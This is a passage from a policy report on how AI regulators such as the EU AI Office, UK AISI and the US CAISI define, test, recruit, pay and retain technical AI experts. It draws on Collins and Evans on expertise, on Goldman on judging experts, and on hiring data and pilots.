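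The federal figures count adverts, and one advert may lead to several hires or to none. The narrowest count also misses some relevant jobs. Brookings found that some recent adverts for posts meant to speed up the government's use of AI never mention AI or technology. The share of technical adverts that mention AI rose from zero in 2016 to around 8% in 2024, but some of that rise may come from a change in vocabulary, since an employer who wanted machine-learning skills in 2016 might well have asked for "data science".

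A loose definition of AI expertise does little harm when it only gives an agency more candidates to choose from. OPM (2024) says that in December 2023 agencies gained a faster way to recruit AI talent, which covered management and program analysts as well as computer scientists. Agencies could still reject any analyst who knew nothing about AI. The same definition would mislead readers of a report on whether the government has enough AI experts, because it would count all of those analysts as experts, whether or not they knew anything about AI.

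These figures also affect how scarce AI experts seem. A minister who hears that the country has 28 million of them will see no shortage, but may see a severe one if the figure is 519,000. Neither figure measures how many people could work for an AI regulator. Most people who meet CSET's new definition have never had to judge whether a model is dangerous. A government tester whose job is to attack other people's models would probably not meet it, because the work doesn't help to develop those models.

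### Doing the work and discussing it

Whether a regulator needs people who can build AI depends on the work they will do. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, distinguished two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, while those with interactional expertise can only discuss it competently with people who do.

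Collins was the best-known example. He had spent decades among the physicists who search for gravitational waves (ripples in space and time). In a test reported in 2006, he and one of these physicists answered the same written questions about the subject, and nine other researchers in the field compared the answers without knowing who had written which. Seven couldn't tell who the physicist was, and two picked Collins.

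Collins and Evans argue that interactional expertise comes from long conversation with practitioners rather than from reading alone, because much of what practitioners know never appears in their papers. An official who has read everything published on AI evaluations may still not know which well-known results evaluators privately distrust.

An agency that runs its own tests needs contributory expertise in testing models, but not necessarily in building them. These skills overlap less than they seem to. A tester has to elicit a finished model's best performance and notice when a result is implausibly good, but may never have trained a large model.

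Reviewing a developer's risk report takes both contributory and interactional expertise. The official should be able to do evaluations, to notice when one is missing, and should be able to discuss model training with the company's engineers well enough to recognise an evasive answer about why it is missing. An incident investigation needs at least one person who can reproduce the failure. For writing rules, interactional expertise in several fields is probably more useful than contributory expertise in one, because the drafter has to understand evidence from security experts, biologists and lawyers.

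Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness can qualify as an expert by "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education", so an agency doesn't need a professor to defend its findings in court. Opposing lawyers will still ask what the witness has actually done, and someone who has only discussed the work will struggle on the stand.

Interactional expertise has two drawbacks for a regulator. Many practitioners worth consulting work for the companies it oversees, so an official may pick up the industry's view of which risks matter along with its vocabulary. Fluency is also easy to mistake for judgement. Collins passed the gravitational-wave test by talking like a physicist, without having to find the mistake in a faulty experiment, which is closer to a regulator's job. An interview that consists only of conversation doesn't test that skill either.

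### Five candidates for one post

Suppose an agency has one vacancy. The new recruit's first task will be to check a developer's claim that its language model can't break into a company's network. The agency tries out four rules:

- **Credential:** a doctorate in computing or statistics
- **Record:** published research on AI, or a model that other people use
- **Competency:** machine learning, programming and statistics
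- **Task:** able to check the developer's claim alone within two weeks

| Candidate | Credential | Record | Competency | Task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision PhD, who has published on finding tumours in scans and rarely uses language models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: could check the statistics but not the attack |
| Security tester with no degree, who has spent ten years breaking into networks for private clients and uses language models daily | No | No | No | Yes |
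| Economist with a doctorate in economics, who has published on AI and wages | No | Yes | No | No |
| Self-taught model trainer with no degree, whose models thousands of people have downloaded | No | Yes | Yes | Partly: could bring out the model's abilities but not judge whether the test network is realistic |
| Neuroscientist with a doctorate, who uses machine learning to analyse brain recordings | No | No | Yes | No |

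The vision PhD is the only candidate who passes on credential, record and competency but could not do the job, while the security tester could do it despite failing on all three. Real candidates would differ less neatly, but an agency that sifted applications by degree, publications or this list of skills would never have interviewed the security tester. The rule "published research on AI" is also too broad, because it lets in the economist, who has studied AI's effects on wages but never examined a model.

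The best candidate depends on the task. If the agency wanted to know whether a shopping chatbot makes people overspend, the economist would probably be the best choice, because much of modern economics involves measuring what causes people to change their behaviour. For interpretability work, the neuroscientist might learn fastest. The security tester would be little use for either task. But if the agency used one set of rules for all its AI posts, judging the candidates by credential, record or competency would give the same results for every task.

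If the agency had money for a second post, it could hire both the security tester and the model trainer, neither of whom has a degree. Each has contributory expertise that the other lacks, and they would need only enough interactional expertise to understand each other.

If an agency has only one post, hiring purely for the first task is risky, because it will still employ the security tester when the next case is about something else. The agency would do better to define the post by two or three tasks, including one it doesn't face yet, and to use the list of skills only to decide whom to invite. A second task might be to find out whether leaked test questions had inflated a model's score. The vision PhD could do that and the security tester probably couldn't, so the agency would have to decide which problem it expects more often.

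## Testing candidates when the recruiters are not experts

An agency that sets candidates a realistic task still needs an expert to mark the answers. If a new agency borrows one, it first has to decide whether that person is an expert.

Plato raised this problem in *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice who has no time to become an expert can justifiably trust one expert over another who contradicts them. Goldman's typical novice is a juror. A recruiter comparing two candidates is in a similar position, but can choose the questions and look into each person's past.

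### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use. The last two columns apply them to hiring in AI.

| Evidence | What a recruiter could do | How well it works in a young, divided field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The experts' arguments | Have a candidate defend a claim against a critic | Moderately, but a polished speaker can mislead |
| Agreement from other experts | Count how many share the candidate's view | Poorly, because experts copy each other and may be evenly split |
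| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Check degrees and references | Poorly, because few institutions have had time to earn trust as judges |
| Interests and biases | Ask who has paid the candidate | Well, but many good candidates have ties to developers |
| Track record | Compare past claims with what happened | Best, although most records are short |

A novice usually can't check the technical premises of an argument, but Goldman thinks a novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. This difference is weak evidence that the first expert knows more, and he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression.

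References are weaker evidence than they seem if the referees influence each other. Suppose 5% of applicants are able, and a referee praises 80% of the able ones and 20% of the rest. Praise from that referee raises the chance that a candidate is able from 5% to about 17%. Praise from a second, equally accurate referee who judges independently raises it to about 46%. If the second referee merely repeats the first one's opinion, the chance stays at about 17%. According to Goldman, a second opinion adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that this principle does not always hold, but accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea. Goldman considers shared influences extremely common among people in the same field, and they are probably stronger in a small field.

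A recruiter without technical knowledge can still ask about a candidate's financial interests, which can bias their conclusions. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect, because the referees have it too.

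Track records are useful because anyone may later be able to check an answer that only an expert could give at the time. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse. Only an astronomer can predict one a century ahead, but anyone can see on the day whether the prediction was right. AI changes so fast that degrees go out of date, but this also means that predictions can often be checked within months. A recruiter can compare what a candidate wrote about the abilities of the next generation of models with what those models turned out to do. The predictions have to be specific, since anyone could have predicted that models would improve.

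### CVs, questionnaires and multiple-choice tests

Most government recruitment starts with personnel staff reading CVs. They can check dates and degrees but can't tell whether someone who "led model evaluations" designed the tests or only handled the logistics. They may also favour people who know how government applications work. American government CVs are traditionally long and detailed, while private employers expect short ones, so a good company researcher can look underqualified.

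The EU AI Office searches for candidates in a database. According to the European Commission, when a post becomes vacant, the office looks for the "best matches" among people who have expressed an interest and may invite them to a test, an interview or both. Candidates must also register with the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which recruits for the EU institutions. EPSO's *Call for Expression of Interest for Contract Staff* (2026) lists 37 profiles, including childcare staff, proofreaders and archivists, but none for AI. An AI safety researcher has to pick the nearest one, such as information technology or IT security.

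American agencies long relied on questionnaires in which applicants rated their own skills. These are quick to process, but they reward people who overrate themselves. OPM's *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Consolidated Report to Congress* (2025) found that about 91% of job adverts in public competitions in the 2025 fiscal year relied on such questionnaires alone. Under current rules, agencies may use them only to check minimum requirements, with a few exceptions. OPM wrote in *Trust but Verify* that it had "ended this practice". But its *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Governmentwide Implementation Plan* (2026) reports that early in 2026, only 34.3% of adverts in public competitions included a technical or off-the-shelf test.

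General multiple-choice tests at least measure something directly. The EU's tests for contract staff, known as CAST, have 40 questions and take 65 minutes:

| Part | Questions | Minutes | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbal reasoning | 20 | 35 | 10 out of 20 |
| Numerical reasoning | 10 | 20 | 10 out of 20, combined with abstract reasoning |
| Abstract reasoning | 10 | 10 | (as above) |

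Candidates take the tests in their strongest EU language. A pass is valid for ten years for every profile at the same level or below, so a pass earned when applying to be a translator also counts towards an AI post. Those who fail must generally wait four months before trying again at that level.

The CAST tests are cheap, treat everyone alike and need no expert to mark them. They may also pick out people who learn quickly, which is useful in a changing field. But they contain nothing about AI, so a virologist, a network engineer and an archivist could all get the same score. They work as a minimum standard, but the agency still has to find out who can judge a model. EPSO's rules let the recruiting service set further tests after CAST if it considers them relevant to the job. EPSO's examples are drafting, driving and language tests, but nothing in the rules would stop the AI Office from setting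 a test on evaluations.

The United States is also moving towards general tests. In March 2026 OPM extended its standard tests, which cover skills such as reasoning and reading, from 138 to 412 job categories. OPM counts these tests as meeting the legal requirement for "technical assessments", so an agency can comply without testing any technical skill. It acknowledges that gaps remain for highly technical occupations and allows agencies to develop or buy their own tests for AI posts. The rule also applies to fast-track appointments, according to OPM's *Guidance on Use of Hiring Assessments when Utilizing Direct Hire Authority* (2026).

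### The American pilots with specialist assessors

In 2019 the US Digital Service, then a White House technology team, worked with OPM to test a different approach at two departments. Specialists already working in government, rather than personnel officers, decided who was qualified. U.S. Digital Service's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot Final Report* (2019) describes how it worked:

1. In a workshop, the specialists agreed what a new recruit would need to know on the first day.
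2. They wrote a short advert in place of the usual copy of the official job description.
3. They read two or three pages of each applicant's work history.
4. One specialist interviewed each remaining applicant by phone, using set questions, and another gave those who passed a second interview at a different level of difficulty.
5. Personnel officers checked that the specialists had recorded a reason for each rejection, and only then applied the legal preference for military veterans.

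Both pilots were for information technology posts. The comparison figures come from earlier recruitment at the same departments.

| | Share of applicants rated qualified | Number rated qualified | Number selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health and Human Services, before | 51% | 124 | 3 |
| Health and Human Services, pilot | 22% | 36 | 7 |
| Interior, before | 95% | 73 | 0 |
| Interior, pilot | 11% | 25 | 13 |

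Under the old method at the Interior Department, nearly all applicants were rated qualified, and managers then hired none of them. In the pilots, managers made their first selections within 11 to 16 days of receiving the list of candidates, compared with a government average of 37 days.

These results are encouraging but limited. The Interior comparison relies on a single earlier recruitment round, and vacancies were not randomly assigned to the two methods. The pilots also measured whether managers chose someone from the list, which shows that managers trusted the list but not that the people they chose did the job well.

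The method also takes a lot of specialists' time. A group of eight to ten could not review more than 100 to 200 applications, so both departments closed their adverts on the day they reached 100, which took two days. The U.S. Digital Service recognised that this favours people who apply fast or hear about the job in advance. Because of the time involved, the U.S. Digital Service's *Subject Matter Expert Qualification Assessments* recommends the method for senior technical posts with at least five vacancies, which rules out many small AI teams unless they recruit together.

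Later rounds show that agencies can share the work. U.S. Digital Service's *Results* covers 17 rounds involving 42 agencies. Of 6,450 applicants, 933 passed (about 14%), and managers selected 406. The round most relevant to AI was a joint search for data scientists, in which 107 of 513 applicants passed. Managers selected 105 of them, but only 50 accepted an offer. When the Environmental Protection Agency tried to fill four IT posts, only two of 102 applicants passed.

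The federal government's hiring plan of May 2025 requires specialists to evaluate CVs and interviews, according to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), but practice is some way behind. Although 34.3% of adverts had a technical or off-the-shelf test, some of those tested only general skills, so specialists probably assessed applicants for a much smaller share. OPM aims for competency-based assessments in 75% of competitive posts in the 2026 fiscal year and all of them by 2028. But only 15% of 117 agencies had psychologists dedicated to designing and running such tests, and Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) found that agencies also lack money for technical tests. OPM no longer has a permanent evaluation team and is still developing a measure of how good the new recruits are, so it may reach its targets without knowing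 whether hiring has improved.

A new AI agency hiring its first AI expert has to borrow assessors, whereas the two departments already employed IT specialists who could do the job. If the borrowed assessors all come from one company or research group, their judgements will not be independent.

### Work samples

In a work sample, candidates do a small piece of the actual job. For a post reviewing developers' safety reports, the agency could give each candidate a ten-page report on an invented model and two hours to find what is wrong with it. The report might contain three planted flaws:

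- The developer let the model try each hacking task only once.
- Some of the test questions had appeared in the model's training data.
- The developer left the safeguards on, so refusals counted as inability.

Asking candidates to find flaws planted in a report partly solves the problem of needing experts to recognise experts. The agency needs an expert to write the report and the answer key, but a personnel officer can then check whether a candidate found the flaws. Two or three borrowed experts could write such a test in a few days, whereas interviewing hundreds of applicants would take them weeks.

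The best candidate may find a fourth flaw that is missing from the answer key, and a personnel officer would mark it as a mistake. An expert should therefore review any answer outside the key. Candidates working at home could also give the report to a language model. The agency can either supervise the test or allow any tools and then question each candidate for 15 minutes about their answer.

Designing an evaluation is a harder task and shows more about a candidate's ability. A candidate might have an hour to plan a test of whether a model helps untrained people commit fraud, choosing whom to compare, how many people to recruit and what result would change their mind. There is no single right answer, so only specialists can mark it. It makes sense to keep this task for the last few candidates. The US Digital Service concluded that long tests would put off the most in-demand applicants, though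 two agencies successfully replaced the first interview with a written exercise.

### The effect of a better screen

Suppose 400 people apply to an agency and 20 of them could do the job well. A screen based on CVs and questionnaires passes 60% of the able applicants and 20% of the rest, while one designed by specialists passes 85% and 5%.

| | CVs and questionnaires | Specialists' screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
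| Able applicants who pass | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Others who pass | 76 of 380 | 19 of 380 |
| Length of the list | 88 | 36 |
| Share of the list who are able | 14% | 47% |

If the managers can't tell which candidates are able and pick three at random, the chance that none is able is about 64% with the first list and 14% with the second.

Most of the improvement comes from rejecting more of the unsuitable applicants, who outnumber the able ones 19 to 1. If the first screen passed 85% of the able applicants but still passed 20% of the rest, only 18% of those who passed would be able. If it still passed only 60% of the able applicants but passed just 5% of the rest, 39% of those who passed would be able.

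Four hundred applications are too many for a small group of specialists, so the agency could use a lenient first screen. If this passed 90% of the able applicants and 40% of the rest, 170 people would remain. The specialists' screen would then pass about 15 able people and 8 others, assuming the two screens' errors are unrelated. The agency would lose about two more able applicants than if the specialists had assessed everyone, but about two-thirds of the people on its final list would be able, and the specialists would have less than half the work.

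In real recruitment nobody knows these rates, because an agency never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. It can estimate them roughly by giving the work sample to 20 randomly chosen candidates who failed the first screen. If several of them do well, the first screen is too strict or selects for the wrong things.

### The first senior appointment

In late 2024, the EU AI Office advertised for a Lead Scientific Adviser to direct its scientific work on general-purpose models, particularly testing and evaluation. In May 2025, Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the post was still empty despite "dozens of applications", less than three months before the rules for those models took effect.

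The number of applications doesn't show whether the candidates were weak or the Commission was slow to choose. The Commission did limit its options by preferring a European. Two years earlier, it had appointed an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief economist, with a say over cases against large technology companies. She withdrew after politicians, including the French president, objected to her nationality.

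Some outsiders had feared that the Commission would promote one of its own officials to the post of adviser. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel argued that the Commission was very unlikely to have a highly qualified AI scientist on its staff, and pointed out that Britain and the United States had recruited former DeepMind and OpenAI researchers. They also expected the adviser to strongly influence hiring, and thought that good scientists would be reluctant to join an office without a well-qualified leader.

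An insider would know how to get a decision through the Commission, but a deputy can supply that knowledge more easily than scientific judgement. The evidence from Britain is that within three months its institute had hired people with over 50 years' combined experience at leading AI companies. This shows that it could attract such people, but not that they regulate well. Goldman's paper gives a better reason to take the first appointment seriously. Once a novice has good grounds to trust a few experts, those experts can assess and train others. Mistakes spread the same way, because a poor first appointee will choose poor assessors and nobody at the agency will be able to tell.

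By summer 2026 the post had gone to an outsider, Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes him as internationally recognised for work on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems. Verification means checking, often by mathematical proof, that a system meets its specification. Other scientists can examine Abate's long public record, and he came from a university rather than a company the office supervises.

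He arrived as the office was preparing to recruit about 40 contract staff. If he helps choose the technology specialists among them, the office will have a scientist who can recognise other scientists, which it lacked in 2024. It would still need to borrow an assessor for posts outside his field, such as those in biology.

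## Recruiting and keeping the experts

After finding a suitable candidate, an agency still has to make an offer the person will accept and then give them reasons to stay. The EU AI Office and UK AISI compete for some of the same people. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that Friederike Grosse-Holz had left AISI for the office's safety unit, and that at least two members of the office had moved to AISI that year. These two bodies and CAISI in Washington want similar experts but differ widely in money, hiring rules and political backing, so comparing them is a good way to find out why the experts are hard to hire.

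### Money, staff and terms

The European figures in this table come mainly from the European Commission's 2026 call, Transformer, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The British figures come from the AI Security Institute's web pages and its June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*. The American budget comes from ABC News.

| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | CAISSI |
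| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | €46.5m (reported in 2025) | £66m a year (2026) | $10m a year (November 2026) |
| Staff | 71 in the two enforcement units (August 2026) | About 200, over 100 of them technical (June 2026) | Money for about 40 (estimate) |
| Hiring | Takes several months (2025) | Can skip open competition for some specialist posts | Can skip most competition rules for AI posts until 2028 |
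| Nationality | EU citizens only | Almost any for technical posts | US citizens for most federal posts |
| Contract | One year, extendable to six in total | Fixed term for people who skip open competition | Permanent or fixed term |
| Leadership | Safety unit had no head from June 2024 to December 2025 | New director in August 2026 | No permanent director since July 2026 |

In August 2025 UK AISI said that it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. By June 2026 the total had fallen to about 200 while the technical staff had grown, so the institute either lost many policy and operations staff or changed which staff it counts. DSIT (2026), the annual report of the science department that runs the institute, also puts the technical staff at over 100.

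In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the EU unit that evaluates models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, put the safety unit at over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. On either count, UK AISI has more than twice as many technical staff.

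Virkkunen also said the whole AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026. It had more than 125 in autumn 2025 and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of that year, so it appears to have missed its target. The 40 or so posts planned for 2027 would bring the two enforcement units to about 111 people if nobody left. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that they needed at least 200. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks asked the Commission in September 2026 to expand the 36-person team to 160 by 2030.

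CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. If each employee costs $250,000 in salary, pension and overheads, the money pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. The gap may soon widen, because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI in October.

### Pay in government and industry

The industry median below and the American pay limits come from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Currency conversions use Transformer's 2025 exchange rate of about $1.35 to the pound.

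| Job | Annual pay in US dollars |
| --- | --- |
| EU AI Office, advertised posts (2025) | 55,000–120,000, lightly taxed |
| UK AISI, most technical offers | 88,000–196,000 |
| US federal staff, top of the main pay scale (2025) | 195,200 |
| US federal staff, the same with bonuses (2025) | 250,600 |
| UK AISI, chief research officer (June 2026) | 311,000–324,000 |
| Median software engineer at AI companies (2026) | Over 500,000 |
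| Technical staff at the top AI companies (2025) | Often over 1 million |

None of the three governments pays close to what industry does. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the Commission's salaries would be good in almost any other sector. The median engineer in industry earns about two and a half times the top of UK AISI's usual pay range, and the best-known researchers earn far more.

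The pay gaps between the governments are smaller than they look. The top of UK AISI's usual range is almost the same as the top of the main American federal scale. Someone who earns £145,000 in Britain keeps about £89,000 ($120,000) after income tax and National Insurance, before pension contributions. That equals the highest salary in the Commission's adverts, on which staff pay a fairly low EU tax and no national income tax. Pay alone is therefore unlikely to explain why Britain hired faster.

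Britain has more freedom than the European Commission to pay particular people more. The AI Security Institute splits technical pay into a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", so it can pay an engineer more than a policy official of the same rank. In June 2026 it advertised for two equal co-leaders, offering the chief research officer at least £230,000 and the director at most £162,500. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to attract people from companies.

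American agencies can add a bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% if OPM agrees, but total pay can't exceed $250,600. Someone at the top of the main scale reaches $244,000 with the ordinary bonus, so OPM's approval can add only another $6,600. According to Mahmood, recruits from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. If they expect the shares to keep rising, having to sell could put them off more than the salary.

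Since no agency can outbid companies on pay, it has to offer something they don't. UK AISI advertises freedom from product pressure, the chance to publish and early access to models from several competing developers. An engineer at one company would rarely see a rival's unreleased model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government despite its lower salaries.

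### A week or several months

Good candidates have other offers, so slow hiring loses them. New employees at AI companies normally start about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). UK AISI approached the commission, which regulates recruitment to the British civil service, in 2024 because open competition was far too slow to match that.

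British law already allowed the commission to exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justified it. The commission tried giving UK AISI a "class approval", which covers a type of role in advance, so the institute doesn't need permission for each person. In return, the institute had to put every candidate through technical and behavioural interviews and report on how it used the exemption. The commission began with a small number of appointments, allowed more as its confidence grew, and has since offered the arrangement to other organisations.

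The whole change took place under existing legislation, which suggests that hiring law can be less rigid than it appears if the regulator is willing to experiment. However, the commission is describing its own success and gives no figure for how long UK AISI now takes to hire someone. When the institute fills a post without open competition, people outside its networks may never hear of the vacancy, and a small circle of researchers may end up recruiting its friends. Technical interviews limit only the second risk.

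Hiring at the EU AI Office took several months in 2025. Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce AI risks, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The latest round may be slower. Applications closed on 8 September 2026 for posts the Commission will fill during 2027, so a successful candidate could wait about 4 to 15 months. The Commission may postpone or cancel the posts if the budget falls short.

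Such delays shrink the pool of candidates. Suppose that each month 15% of the suitable candidates still waiting accept another job. An agency that hires in one month keeps 85% of its candidates, while one that takes six months keeps only 38%. To fill 40 posts, the faster agency needs about 47 suitable candidates and the slower one about 106. The strongest candidates probably leave first, so the slower agency also hires weaker recruits.

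Nationality rules shrink the pool further. The EU AI Office can hire only EU citizens, who must also know two official EU languages. Informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities also slowed its hiring, according to Transformer. Siddhi Pal of the European think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small, and that many sought-after experts move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

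UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, but some posts require security vetting. The lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A foreign researcher could start testing chatbots immediately but might wait years to see intelligence about who is misusing them. Similarly, the institute opened the chief research officer's job to a wide range of nationalities, but applied the ordinary civil service rules to the director, who leads on national security.

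### Keeping people

The Commission offers its new AI recruits a one-year contract at first, with a maximum of six years. These contracts make it easier to change the staff mix later, but they are a risk for someone with a permanent job elsewhere, who would have to move to Brussels with no guarantee of a second year. Those who stay for the full six years will have to leave just when they know the work best. Short contracts can also affect an official's judgement, because someone investigating a developer near the end of a contract has reason to wonder who will employ them next. The Commission's conflict-of-interest rules apply to the posts but can't remove that worry.

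The number of empty posts depends on how long people stay and how quickly the agency replaces them. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical agency with 40 posts that starts looking for a replacement on the day someone leaves.

| Average stay | Empty posts if hiring takes six months | Empty posts if hiring takes one month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 months | 10 | 2 |
| 3 years | 6 | 1 |
| 6 years | 3 | 1 or none |

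An agency that loses people after 18 months would fill more posts by hiring faster than by persuading everyone to stay twice as long. But new staff are less useful at first, because they may need half a year to learn how a developer's models behave and whom to ask about them. An agency with short stays goes through that learning period more often.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had trouble keeping its scientific leaders. The publication Transformer named Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind, among AISI's top recruits, but AISI's careers page now lists him as its former chief scientist and the Oxford professor Yarin Gal as a former research director. In autumn 2026 AISI was again inviting interest in the research director's job. Its adverts for two co-leaders said the director was expected to stay at least three years and the chief research officer only one, but neither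 minimum is binding.

The institute has filled other senior posts with people who already knew it. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that the institute's new director, Henry de Zoete, had played a key role in setting it up. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September. The institute can probably survive the loss of a chief scientist if people like these and most of its hundred technical staff remain.

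The EU AI Office hired specialists before it had anyone to lead them. The post of head of AI safety was vacant from the office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, also reported that a recent departure would lead to further leadership changes. The post of Lead Scientific Adviser was still vacant then too, so for its first year and a half the office lacked the two people most likely to attract other scientists.

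### CAISSI's directors

CAISI's leadership changed far more abruptly. In April 2026 the US government hired a director and fired them within days. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has also been the centre's acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular models.

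CAISSI's informal reporting line to the White House could help or harm recruitment. Some people told the Associated Press that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Critics feared that officials might alter or hold back findings to suit the technology industry. Researchers considering a job there would have reason to worry too, because testers who can't publish have little to show their next employer.

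The effect on staff is hard to measure. The centre has lost people, but the Associated Press did not say how many or why they left. Still, good candidates will probably hesitate when they cannot tell who will be in charge in three months.

### The federal hiring drive and the cuts of 2025

Federal hiring outside CAISI offers more evidence on whether experts will join the US government. In October 2023 President Biden ordered agencies to recruit AI specialists quickly. OPM gave them direct-hire authority for AI posts, which lets agencies skip most of the usual ranking and competition rules. That authority now runs until 2028. By July 2024 the White House reported more than 200 new recruits. That is a small number for the whole federal government, but it roughly matches the total staff of UK AISI two years later.

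In 2025 the Trump administration cut the federal workforce, dismissing thousands of employees who were still on probation, which usually lasts one or two years. These recent recruits had the weakest legal protection, so an agency that had hired its AI experts in 2024 could lose them before it lost colleagues with older skills.

The IRS, for example, lost 63 people from its research and statistics unit in the 2025 cuts, and other divisions working on AI also shrank, according to CDO Magazine's *GAO Warns IRS Lacks AI Talent and Strategy Amid Staff Cuts* (2026). Not all 63 were AI experts, and the agency wanted AI staff to build tools for its own use rather than to evaluate other people's. But its officials told government auditors that they had not identified the skills they needed or made any plan to fill the gaps. Without knowing which skills it needs, an agency can't tell which departing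 employees it most needs to keep.

An agency can have permission to hire experts and still leave posts empty. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office charged since 2022 with overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The Pentagon is the richest department in the US government and has some of its most generous powers to hire experts, so a shortage of money or legal powers probably doesn't explain the seven vacancies. It seems more likely that filling them was a low priority, although few suitable people may have wanted the work.

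The government then began recruiting technologists again. In December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, which plans to place 1,000 people in technical jobs at federal agencies for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, Mahmood writes. Registering interest takes little effort, and most of these people were probably not AI safety researchers. Still, if only 5% could do the work, there would be 1,750 suitable candidates for 1,000 places. The response suggests that many technical people would consider working for the government, at least for a year or two.

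### Two explanations for the shortage

Scherer's argument implies that experts are hard to find because the field is broad and changes quickly, and because developers hold most of the knowledge. A rival explanation is that suitable people would work for governments, but governments fail to hire them because of money, hiring law and a lack of political support.

The second explanation accounts better for the differences between the three bodies than the nature of the field does. All three were looking for similar people at the same time, so the nature of the field should have made hiring about equally hard for each of them, but their results differed. UK AISI had about 90 technical staff within two years of its launch in November 2023. The EU AI Office recruited 27 technology specialists in its first two hiring rounds in 2024, and two years later most of a safety unit of about 40 had technical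 backgrounds. The US has the world's largest AI industry, yet its government's testing centre has the smallest budget and the least stable leadership of the three.

Comparing the bodies in pairs suggests which obstacles matter in each place. Britain and the United States have similar pay limits for ordinary technical staff, and both can bypass open competition. They differ most in budget and political stability, so a smaller budget and less stable support probably hold CAISI back. Britain and the EU are closer on take-home pay, and the AI Office has firmer political backing than UK AISI in one respect, because its duties are in law. The Commission's main handicaps are slow hiring and the citizenship rule, although UK AISI also started with more than twice as much money.

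The field still matters because it determines how much these obstacles hinder hiring. Companies pay $500,000 for engineers because their skills are scarce. If those skills were common, the Commission could take six months to hire someone without losing many candidates, and a salary of $120,000 would look generous. An agency can hire a lawyer through a slow procedure that would ruin its search for an expert on AI agents.

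UK AISI may also be nearing a limit on its growth. It added about four technical staff a month up to August 2025, but only one or two a month, after departures, over the next ten months. The institute may have reached the size its budget allowed. It may also have hired most of the people willing to take a large pay cut for interesting public work, in which case each further recruit will be harder to find. If it spends much of the extra £120 million on salaries and its technical staff still barely grows, the scarcity of experts will look more important than it does now.

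The British success is weaker evidence about regulators than about testing bodies, because UK AISI does not enforce any law. Its researchers can choose interesting problems and publish what they find, whereas a technical official at the AI Office may spend months documenting a case that a company's lawyers will attack. Some people who enjoy the research would refuse the enforcement work. UK AISI also depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, so its staff rarely have to confront companies they may want to work for later. Nobody knows how many would stay if Parliament let the institute fine those companies.

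London's large AI industry also complicates the comparison, because an engineer can join UK AISI and later return to a company without moving house. Headcounts don't measure skill either. An office of 40 might have better judges of AI systems than one with a hundred technical staff, many of whom could be good at tests that are now out of date.

### Powers that Congress could add

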